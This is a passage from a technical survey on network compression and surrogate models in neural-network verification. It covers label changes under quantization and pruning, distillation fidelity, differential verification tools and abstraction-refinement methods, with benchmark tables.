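A network's accuracy can stay the same even when its labels change. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) used standard software to convert image classifiers to 8-bit integer arithmetic, then compared their labels before and after conversion on 7,854 images. One conversion of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, lowered accuracy by 0.15 percentage points but changed 4.07% of the labels, or about 320 images. It corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, and the other hundred or so changes replaced one wrong label with another. In a typical case from another conversion, the original network gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, and the converted network labeled the image "cocker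 spaniel".

When a conversion preserved accuracy, the labels it changed were mostly on images where the original network's top two probabilities were close. In one conversion of DeiT-tiny, a small vision transformer, 84% of the changed labels were on the 10% of images with the smallest gap between those probabilities. Conversions that damaged accuracy also changed many labels that the original network had predicted with confidence.

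Rane therefore suggests testing on the 200 inputs with the smallest gaps, chosen using the original network's outputs before any conversion. This test detected all 40 image conversions that changed at least 0.5% of labels, while testing on 200 random images detected 95% of them. The test should also work for piecewise-affine surrogates, though it would miss a narrow spike between the chosen inputs. Integer conversion isn't designed to reduce the number of regions, so Rane's percentages don't predict how many labels a surrogate with few regions would change.

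### Which inputs change

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) tested whether compression affects all inputs equally. For each setting, they trained 30 networks from scratch and removed a share of the weights during training. They looked for classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy did, and for images whose most common predicted label across the 30 networks changed. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images.

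| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

At the 5% significance level, about 50 classes would show a significant change in accuracy by chance, so the 68 found at 30% pruning are weak evidence of a real effect. The 372 found at 70% pruning are far more than chance would produce, even though overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The losses were concentrated in fewer classes than the gains.

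The affected images were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly. In a study with 85 participants, 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label and 44% required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of the other images in each case. Some of the changes therefore occur on images without a clear right answer.

Pruning also made the networks more sensitive to corrupted images. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy fell by 40% relative to the unpruned network on images with shot noise (random speckling), but by only 8% on images with altered brightness. Testing only on clean images would not have revealed most of this loss.

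Later work found similar patterns in language models. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) summarises Hua and colleagues' study of 50 models with reduced numerical precision. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, while overall bias scores changed by less than 2%. Differences between demographic groups reached 18.6%, which the averages did not show.

### Students that could match their teachers

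A surrogate may fail to copy a network exactly even if it has enough regions to do so. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained student networks to imitate the outputs of teacher networks, which often had the same architecture. They also measured how often a teacher agreed with students of a different teacher, because any two good classifiers agree on many inputs.

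For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, students gave the same label as the teacher on over 99% of MNIST test images when trained on enough images. For ResNet-56, a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80%. When the teacher combined five such networks, the best students reached 86% agreement, and students of a different teacher often did nearly as well.

The students failed to match their teachers mainly because of the training process. A ResNet-20 student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. But when Stanton and colleagues moved the student's random starting weights 37.5% of the way towards the teacher's final weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%. This is a reason to prefer surrogates made by editing the original network, such as by merging neurons, over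 networks trained from scratch to copy it.

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reports a much larger test, with over 4,000 models. In one comparison, using ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a student trained to imitate the teacher disagreed with it on 15.1% of test images. A network trained without the teacher disagreed with it on 15.3%, so imitation made almost no difference. When the teacher's training included heavy data augmentation, the student disagreed with it on 13.6% of test images and the other network on 19.6%.

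In that second case, agreement rose by about 12 percentage points on images the teacher got wrong, and by much less on images it got right. Part of this difference is expected, because separately trained networks already agree on most images the teacher gets right. Mason-Williams and colleagues see a safety risk in students that inherit the teacher's errors, but an auditor needs a surrogate that reproduces them.

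Closer imitation does not consistently improve accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that higher fidelity went with larger accuracy gains, although fidelity never reached 100%. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between agreement and performance. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report the losses that matter for a student model's intended use, as well as the score it retains.

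### Far from the data

Outside the range of the data, a surrogate's error can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues proved that every ray from the origin eventually enters an activation region and never leaves it. This is because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot return to it.

In that last region the network is affine, and a ReLU surrogate is also affine far enough out. If their affine maps are $Ax+c$ and $A'x+c'$, the difference at a distant point $\beta x$ is

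$$N(\beta x)-g(\beta x)=\beta\,(A-A')\,x+(c-c').$$

Unless $(A-A')x=0$, this grows in proportion to $\beta$. Training data near the origin may say little about either slope.

The example $f$ is flat beyond $x=1.2$, but the two-leaf tree fitted to it on $[0,3]$ has a slope of about 0.0036 on its second piece. The tree differs from $f$ by only 0.002 at $x=3$, but by about 3.6 at $x=1{,}000$. The surrogate $g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.1)$ is also flat beyond $x=1.2$ and matches $f$ exactly there, even though its worst-case error on $[0,3]$ is slightly larger than the tree's.

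For classifiers, Hein and colleagues proved that the probability of one class approaches 1 along almost every ray if no two classes have the same slopes in the final region. The class whose score rises fastest along the ray wins, so a surrogate with slightly different slopes can choose another class with equal confidence. Suppose the difference between two class scores at position $\beta$ along the ray is $0.01\beta$ for the network and $-0.01\beta$ for the surrogate. At $\beta=1$ both classifiers are almost undecided, but at $\beta=1{,}000$ they assign 99.995% probability to different classes.

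The theorem requires an unbounded domain, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. On a bounded domain the error is finite, but it can still be large in parts of the domain that the data do not cover.

### Exact agreement on a stated domain

One reply to these examples is that a surrogate only has to be faithful on plausible inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) distinguishes empirical surrogates, which approximate a model on a finite sample, from faithful surrogates, which must equal it everywhere on a stated domain. The domain can be the whole input space or only its plausible part.

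An exact surrogate can often be simpler if it only has to match the network's labels and not its values, as with Schlüter's decision trees. Suppose a classifier accepts an input when $f(x)\ge 0.55$. On $[0,3]$ this happens exactly when $x\ge 0.55$, so the single affine function $x$ gives the same decisions as the three-piece $f$, although their values differ by 1.9 at $x=3$.

Most work on exact agreement over plausible inputs concerns ensembles of decision trees, which add up the scores of many trees. *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) starts from FIPE, an earlier method that removes trees without changing the predicted class for any input. Some of these inputs are impossible, such as one with both zero prior offences and more than three.

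To exclude such inputs, PINE fits a simple probability model to the data and gives less likely inputs higher scores. It then sets a threshold using a separate calibration sample. With 99 calibration inputs and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new input from the same distribution is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so its score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 95%.

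Inside this region, a mixed-integer program searches for an input on which the original and pruned ensembles predict different classes. If it finds one, PINE reweights the trees to correct the disagreement and searches again. This repeats until the solver proves that the two ensembles agree throughout the region. The table shows average results for ensembles of 30 trees on a diabetes dataset.

| Method | Guaranteed share of new inputs | Trees removed | Test inputs with the same label |
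|---|---|---|---|
| FIPE | 100% | 17.3% | 100% |
| PINE | 95% | 22.7% | 100% |
| PINE | 60% | 34.7% | 99.9% |
| PINE | 20% | 55.3% | 98.3% |

A smaller guaranteed region allows more pruning, and the labels rarely change even outside it, but the trees in this test were only two levels deep. Across 12 datasets with a 20% guarantee, increasing the depth from two to five cut the share of trees that PINE could remove from 67% to 34% and raised the average running time from 4 seconds to over 15 minutes.

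The guarantee also depends on the definition of "plausible". With a 95% target, a group that makes up 4% of the population could lie entirely outside the region, and compression may affect such rare inputs most. *PACE* (2026) defines plausibility with an isolation forest, which treats an input as an outlier if a few random splits separate it from the rest. Vidal and Ferry also describe a method that guarantees agreement only where the original ensemble is confident. This permits more pruning but excludes close decisions, where Rane found most of the changed labels.

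If the population changes, PINE's guarantee weakens because new inputs may fall outside the region more often than the calibration inputs did. Optimisation creates a similar problem because a solver searches for extreme inputs rather than typical ones. The remedy is to add the region as a constraint to the optimisation problem, which PINE allows because its plausibility score already has a mixed-integer formulation.

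## What a proof about the surrogate says about the network

If a surrogate satisfies a property with a margin larger than its worst-case error, the network satisfies the property too. The hard part is proving a bound on that error, which can take as much work as verifying the network directly. Some methods avoid the bound by using a surrogate whose output is never below the network's. Others train the network so that it is easy to verify without a surrogate.

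### The margin argument

Suppose we want to prove that a network $f$ never outputs more than $c$ on some domain. If $|f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon$ at every input in the domain, and the surrogate $g$ never exceeds $c-\varepsilon$, then

$$f(x)\;\le\; g(x)+\varepsilon\;\le\; c.$$

In the running example, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and the largest output of $g$ on $[0,3]$ is 1.1, so $f$ cannot exceed 1.15 there. This proves the property "output at most 1.2". The property "output at most 1.12" also holds, because the maximum of $f$ is 1.1, but this argument cannot prove it, because some functions within 0.05 of $g$ reach 1.15.

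The argument can also disprove a property. Since $g$ reaches 1.1, $f$ must reach at least 1.05 somewhere, so "output at most 1" is false. If the surrogate's maximum is $M$, the argument proves or disproves "output at most $c$" for every $c$ except those from $M-\varepsilon$ up to $M+\varepsilon$.

If a classifier's surrogate can be off by $\varepsilon$ in each score, the gap between the top two scores can be off by $2\varepsilon$. The network therefore assigns the same class as the surrogate wherever the surrogate's top score leads by more than $2\varepsilon$. The gap is zero on the boundary between two classes, so this argument can prove that the label is constant only on domains away from these boundaries, such as a small neighbourhood of one image.

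All this concerns a single evaluation of the network. In a control loop, the network's output affects its next input, so errors can build up. Suppose that one step of the loop multiplies the difference between two states by at most $L$, and that using the surrogate adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ per step. After $t$ steps the two systems differ by at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{t-1}).$$

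With $L=0.9$ the error bound never exceeds $10\varepsilon$, but with $L=1.1$ it is about $1{,}164\varepsilon$ after 50 steps. An exact list of regions avoids this growth because its error is zero. *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks* (Robinson, Rasheed and San, 2019) converts fully connected ReLU networks into such lists so that engineers can apply existing stability proofs for piecewise-affine systems.

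### Why a measured error is not enough

An average error cannot serve as $\varepsilon$. The network with the narrow spike differs from the surrogate $g(x)=x$ by only 0.001 on average. If we used 0.001 as $\varepsilon$, we would conclude that the network never exceeds 1.001 on $[0,1]$, when it actually reaches 1.501. The largest error in a sample can also be too small, because the sample may miss the spike.

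A sample of test points can establish the error bound $\varepsilon$ only together with a limit on how fast the difference $f-g$ changes. Suppose that changing every input by at most $h$ changes the difference by at most $10h$. If every point of the domain is within 0.001 of a test point in each coordinate, the true maximum error is at most 0.01 above the largest error in the sample. This takes 500 test points on $[0,1]$ and $500^5$, or about 31 trillion, on $[0,1]^5$.

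A theorem can supply $\varepsilon$ without sampling, as the Hausdorff bound does for networks with one hidden layer, but a loose bound can exceed the margin. For $g$ on the ball of radius 3, the bound is 0.106, which proves that $f$ is at most 1.206 but not that it is at most 1.2.

### Verifying the difference of two networks

We can also treat $f-g$ as one larger ReLU network and use a verifier to prove that its output stays between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The simplest approach bounds the two networks separately and subtracts the bounds, which ignores how similar the networks are. On $[0,3]$ both $f$ and $g$ range from 0 to 1.1, so this approach only shows that they differ by at most 1.1.

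Paulsen and colleagues introduced a better method, differential verification, in *ReluDiff* (2020). It pairs the neurons of the two networks and bounds the difference within each pair, layer by layer. Let $h$ and $\tilde h$ be the outputs of the previous layer in the two networks. The inputs to the next layer then differ by

$$W h + b - (\tilde W\tilde h+\tilde b) \;=\; W\,(h-\tilde h) + (W-\tilde W)\,\tilde h + (b-\tilde b).$$

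If the networks have similar weights and the previous layers differ little, every term is small. The ReLU never enlarges a difference, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(\tilde t)$ lies between 0 and $t-\tilde t$. For two identical networks, the method gives a difference of exactly zero in every layer.

In the example, we write the second unit of $g$ as two half-weight copies, $0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.1)+0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.1)$, and pair them with the last two units of $f$. The inputs to the paired units differ by $0.1$ and $-0.1$, so their outputs differ by between $0$ and $0.1$ in one pair and between $-0.1$ and $0$ in the other. Multiplying these differences by the output weight $-0.5$ and adding them shows that $f-g$ lies between $-0.05$ and $0.05$. This gives the exact worst-case error without a search over activation patterns.

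The bounds are rarely exact in deeper networks, but they can still be much tighter than those from analyzing each network separately. In a small example in *NeuroDiff* (2020), the follow-up to *ReluDiff*, separate analysis gives bounds of $-21.83$ and $21.12$ on the difference, while the layer-by-layer method gives $-3.11$ and $2.56$.

In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) bound the difference by passing three zonotopes through the layers, one for each network and one for the difference. When the final bound is too loose, their tool, VeryDiff, halves the input domain and analyses each half separately. The two networks must have the same number of layers, but their widths can differ because VeryDiff can pad the narrower layers with zeros. The method suits surrogates made by merging or removing neurons, but not trees or lists of regions.

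The tests compared networks with pruned versions of themselves. Some of the networks came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose standard networks have 300 hidden neurons in six layers, and the others classified MNIST digits. The table shows how often each tool proved that two networks differ by less than $\varepsilon$, and how often it found an input where they differ by more. Marabou and α,β-CROWN are general-purpose verifiers.

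| Networks | Tool | Bounds proved | Counterexamples found | VeryDiff's median speedup over the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | – |
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 110 | 109 | 141 |
| MNIST | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 | – |
| MNIST | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 | 517 |
| MNIST | Marabou | 10 | 24 | 184 |

The speedups cover only the problems that both tools solved. Teuber and colleagues warn that the figure of 517 may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent most of its time on one refinement step. α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples on MNIST, which they attribute to its attack techniques. VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many bounds on MNIST when it tracked the difference between the two networks as when it did not. This advantage may shrink when the networks' weights differ more, so it may be smaller for surrogates that remove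 most of the regions.

### Proving that the labels match

Bounding the difference between two classifiers' scores doesn't help prove that they always choose the same class. Teuber and colleagues found that it even slowed the proofs down. They explain that the original network's top two scores may be nearly tied, in which case even a tiny difference could change the label. The bound helps only if the original network's top score has a clear lead.

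They therefore require the labels to match only where the original network is confident. If softmax gives the top class a probability of at least $\delta$, with $\delta$ at least 1/2, then its score leads every other score by at least

$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

For $\delta=0.9$, the lead is about 2.2. By the margin argument, if all the surrogate's scores are within 1.09 of the network's, the two give the same label wherever the network is at least 90% confident.

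Teuber and colleagues tested this on pruned networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider. VeryDiff proved 77 such guarantees, while α,β-CROWN proved only 18. The domains were boxes defined by the standard deviations of the inputs, rather than small neighbourhoods of single inputs. But some of the guarantees are nearly empty, because for three networks both tools could prove agreement only where the original was at least 99.99999% confident, which requires a lead of about 16. The guarantee also means less if the original network is overconfident, because it may be highly confident in wrong answers.

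### The cost of certifying the error

In the worst case, certifying $\varepsilon$ is as hard as verifying the network. If the surrogate always outputs zero, for example, proving that its error is at most $\varepsilon$ means proving that the network's output lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, which is an ordinary verification problem. Both problems are coNP-complete for ReLU networks, and Teuber and colleagues proved that checking whether two networks always choose the same class is also coNP-complete.

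For a single property, certifying the surrogate's error can take longer than verifying the network directly. On $[0,3]$, a mixed-integer program needs two switches to find the maximum of $f$, but three to find the largest difference between $f$ and $g$. Certifying the error is most likely to save time when the two networks have similar weights, so that differential verification works well, or when there are many properties to check. If direct verification takes 100 seconds per property, verifying the surrogate takes 10, and the certificate takes 900, the surrogate saves time only when there are more than ten properties.

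Even then, all the properties must lie within the certified domain and have margins larger than $\varepsilon$. A larger domain covers more properties but usually makes $\varepsilon$ larger. For robustness checks on many separate images, certifying each neighbourhood individually would give a smaller $\varepsilon$, but the computation for each certificate would no longer be shared across many properties.

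The margin argument also works in the other direction. Engineers may have tested or verified a large network and want to deploy a smaller version of it. The large network's intended behavior is often hard to write down as a formal property, but "the smaller network stays within $\varepsilon$ of the large one" is easy to state.

Parts of an old proof may also be reusable. A solver proves that no counterexample exists by finding sets of constraints that contradict each other. *MUC-G4* (2025) tries to reuse these sets when verifying a compressed version of the network. Reuse worked well when compression only lowered the precision of the weights. Pruning changed the behaviour of the neurons more, so the new search took more computation.

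### Surrogates that are never too low

If the surrogate's output is never below the network's, any upper limit on the surrogate also holds for the network, without $\varepsilon$. The surrogate $g$ has this property because merging two units with negative output weights by adding them can only raise the output, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)+\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ is at least $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v)$ for any numbers $u$ and $v$. Since $g$ never exceeds 1.1, neither does $f$, which proves "output at most 1.12" after all. But to prove a lower limit without $\varepsilon$, we would need a surrogate that is never above the network.

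Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, construct upper surrogates for networks with any number of layers. They first split each hidden neuron into up to four copies, without changing the function. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising its output either always raises the network's output or always lowers it. They then merge copies of the same type within a layer by adding their outgoing weights. Each incoming weight of the merged neuron is the largest of the copies' corresponding weights if the copies raise the network's output, and the smallest if they lower it.

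In their example, two neurons contribute $8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1-x_2)+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-3x_2)$ to the output, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the outputs of earlier ReLUs and so cannot be negative. Merging the two neurons gives $12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1-x_2)$, which is never smaller than the original sum.

The surrogate may violate a property that the network satisfies, so the method refines it when necessary.

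1. Merge neurons until each hidden layer has at most four.
2. Run a verifier on the small network. If the property holds there, it holds for the original.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, run the original network on that input. If the original violates the property too, the counterexample is real and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, split off a neuron whose merging contributed to the false counterexample, and return to step 2.

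The process must end, because enough splits restore the original function. For $f$, this rule merges the last two units into $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.2)$, since they lower the output and $-1.2$ is the smaller bias. The resulting surrogate, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.2)$, has a maximum of 1.2, which immediately proves that $f$ is at most 1.2. For the bound 1.12, the verifier might return $x=2$, where the surrogate outputs 1.2 but $f$ outputs 1.1. The only possible split restores $f$ itself, so in this case the surrogate saves nothing.

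Elboher and colleagues tested the method with Marabou on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a time limit of 20 hours per query. One set of queries checked two properties on each network, and the other checked whether small changes to an input could change the system's advice. The median times cover the queries that both versions solved.

| Queries | Solved directly | Solved with surrogates | Median time, direct | Median time, surrogates |
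|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on two properties | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 on small input changes | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

Surrogates made the typical query far faster in both sets but left more robustness queries unsolved. Running each query with and without a surrogate in parallel would combine the strengths of both.

For the robustness queries, the surrogate that settled each query had 104 neurons on average, counting inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the original. For the other set it averaged 385, more than the original, because the initial splitting can quadruple the number of neurons. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these larger surrogates were still easier to verify because many of their neurons remained merged. They did not count regions, so their results do not show that the speedup came from having fewer regions.

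The rough initial surrogate in step 1 almost always worked better than a more careful one built by merging only until the property failed on test inputs. Very small networks are so quick to verify that several failed attempts can take less time than one attempt on a larger network.

Later work merges and splits neurons in different ways. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) can also delete a neuron, and chooses each refinement by how much accuracy it restores at the false counterexample. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) builds on the same loop of merging, checking and splitting. For convolutional networks, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the loop is useful only if it reaches an answer before it has rebuilt the original network.

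Another approach bounds the output from both sides at once. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, merge neurons into a smaller network whose weights are intervals. Merging the last two units of $f$ this way would give one unit with a bias anywhere between $-1.2$ and $-1$. A mixed-integer program then finds an output range that is guaranteed to contain the network's true range. Merging more neurons makes the program faster to solve but widens the range.

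### Pruned networks as a source of counterexamples

Pruning makes verification faster, but a pruned network's output can be higher than the original's at some inputs and lower at others. In *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks for Constraints Learning*, Cacciola, Frangioni and Lodi (2023) used pruned MNIST classifiers to search for adversarial examples, slightly altered images that the network misclassifies. To prune a network, they trained it with a penalty that drives all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero, removed those neurons, and trained the rest a little longer. The table shows how long the solver Gurobi took to prove that no adversarial example existed within a distance of 5 from an image, with a limit of 1,800 seconds. Each row covers three pairs of networks.

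| Hidden layers | Neurons left after pruning | Time, unpruned | Time, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 50 | 72–82 of 100 | 8–21 s | 2–4 s |
| 2 layers of 100 | 141–149 of 200 | 35–39 s | 16–18 s |
| 2 layers of 200 | 199–201 of 400 | 782 s, two unfinished | 19–28 s |
| 6 layers of 100 | 302–357 of 600 | 475 and 818 s, one unfinished | 44–231 s |

Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point on average. These proofs are about the pruned networks, so they suffice if the pruned network is the one in use. They prove nothing about the unpruned networks, which came from separate training runs. The answers agreed where the solver finished both versions, but those few cases don't guarantee agreement in the others.

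Unlike a proof about the surrogate, a counterexample can be checked by running the original network on it. When Cacciola and colleagues raised the distance to 20, the solver found an adversarial example for each of the 12 pruned networks, and all 12 examples also fooled the unpruned network of the same starting size. For the six-layer networks, a direct search found nothing in half an hour, while searching the pruned versions found examples in 8 to 130 seconds.

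Pham and colleagues also used their method to look for adversarial examples, searching a pruned network and checking each candidate on the original. They tried this on 160 problems with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers with two or four layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The table shows how often this was faster than searching the original directly when the pruned network was not retrained.

| Share removed | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
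|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing single weights | 67.5% | 71.3% | 89.4% | 92.5% | 83.8% |
| Removing whole neurons | 75.0% | 78.8% | 70.6% | 72.5% | 65.0% |

Some of the pruned networks classified images hardly better than random guessing, but the solver still used them to find inputs that the original network misclassified. Retraining made the heavily pruned networks slightly more useful when only individual weights had been removed, but it took more time than it saved unless many problems used the same network.

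If the search finds no adversarial example in the surrogate, the original network may still have one, because pruning could have removed the feature that causes the misclassification.

### Training for stable neurons

When the network can still be retrained, it may be better to train it to be easier to verify directly. Every proof then applies to the network in use, with no surrogate error to bound. A stable neuron needs no binary variable in a mixed-integer program and adds no boundary inside the domain, so training for stability also tends to reduce the number of regions there.

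A neuron whose input lies between $L$ and $U$ is stable if both bounds have the same sign, so a training penalty can favour stability by discouraging bounds of opposite signs. Plate and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues (2019) with designing a penalty to promote stability and showing that ordinary $\ell_1$ regularisation has a similar effect. They also cite a 2026 method by Tsay that directly penalises wide bounds or the looseness of the solver's relaxation.

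The gains can be large, since strong $\ell_1$ regularisation cut solving times by 97% in the earlier tests on functions of two variables. But stability depends on the domain, and a neuron may be stable in a small neighbourhood of every training image yet switch state from one neighbourhood to another. This kind of training can therefore speed up robustness checks on single images without helping much with a property that covers the whole input space. Too strong a penalty can also reduce accuracy.

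### Verifiers in 2026

Direct verification has improved, so surrogates must perform better to be worth using. Vidal and Ferry report that better algorithms and hardware have made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Elboher and colleagues measured their speedups against Marabou as it was in 2019, and the speedups may be smaller against current tools.

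Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that thirteen tools took part in that year's edition of the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The benchmarks ranged from ACAS Xu to image classifiers such as VGG-16 and vision transformers. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which handles many architectures and smooth activation functions as well as ReLUs.

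This tool relies on one-sided surrogates of a very simple kind. It bounds the network from above and below by affine functions, adjusts their slopes to tighten the bounds, and splits the problem into cases when they are still too loose. For $f$ on $[0,3]$, we can replace each of the last two ReLUs by its input, which is never larger than the ReLU's output. Since both have negative output weights, this gives an upper bound:

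$$f(x)\;\le\; x-0.5\,(x-1)-0.5\,(x-1.2)\;=\;1.1.$$

The constant function 1.1 has one piece and approximates $f$ poorly near zero, where it is off by 1.1. But we can use it to prove that the output is at most 1.12, which we could not prove by applying the margin argument to the far more accurate $g$. A surrogate for this kind of proof only has to be accurate where the network comes close to violating the property.

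Surrogates with merged neurons are also still used. CORA, the tool in sixth place, has an extension that replaces the network with a smaller one, which it refines as needed. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this extension in a framework that produces proofs along with the verifier's answers.

The competition also introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a new format for properties in which a single property can refer to several networks. Users can now state "these two networks differ by at most $\varepsilon$" in a standard form, which should make it easier to compare tools for certifying surrogates. All benchmarks in the main track had a version in the new format.

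Ladner and colleagues also tightened the rules for counterexamples because of rounding. Many verifiers use exact real arithmetic in their reasoning, but computers round the result of each operation. A counterexample very close to the limit may therefore be valid on one machine and not on another. So the exact network is itself a surrogate for the program that runs. If rounding can change the output by at most $\eta$, a proof about a simpler surrogate carries over to the running program only if its margin is at least $\varepsilon+\eta$.
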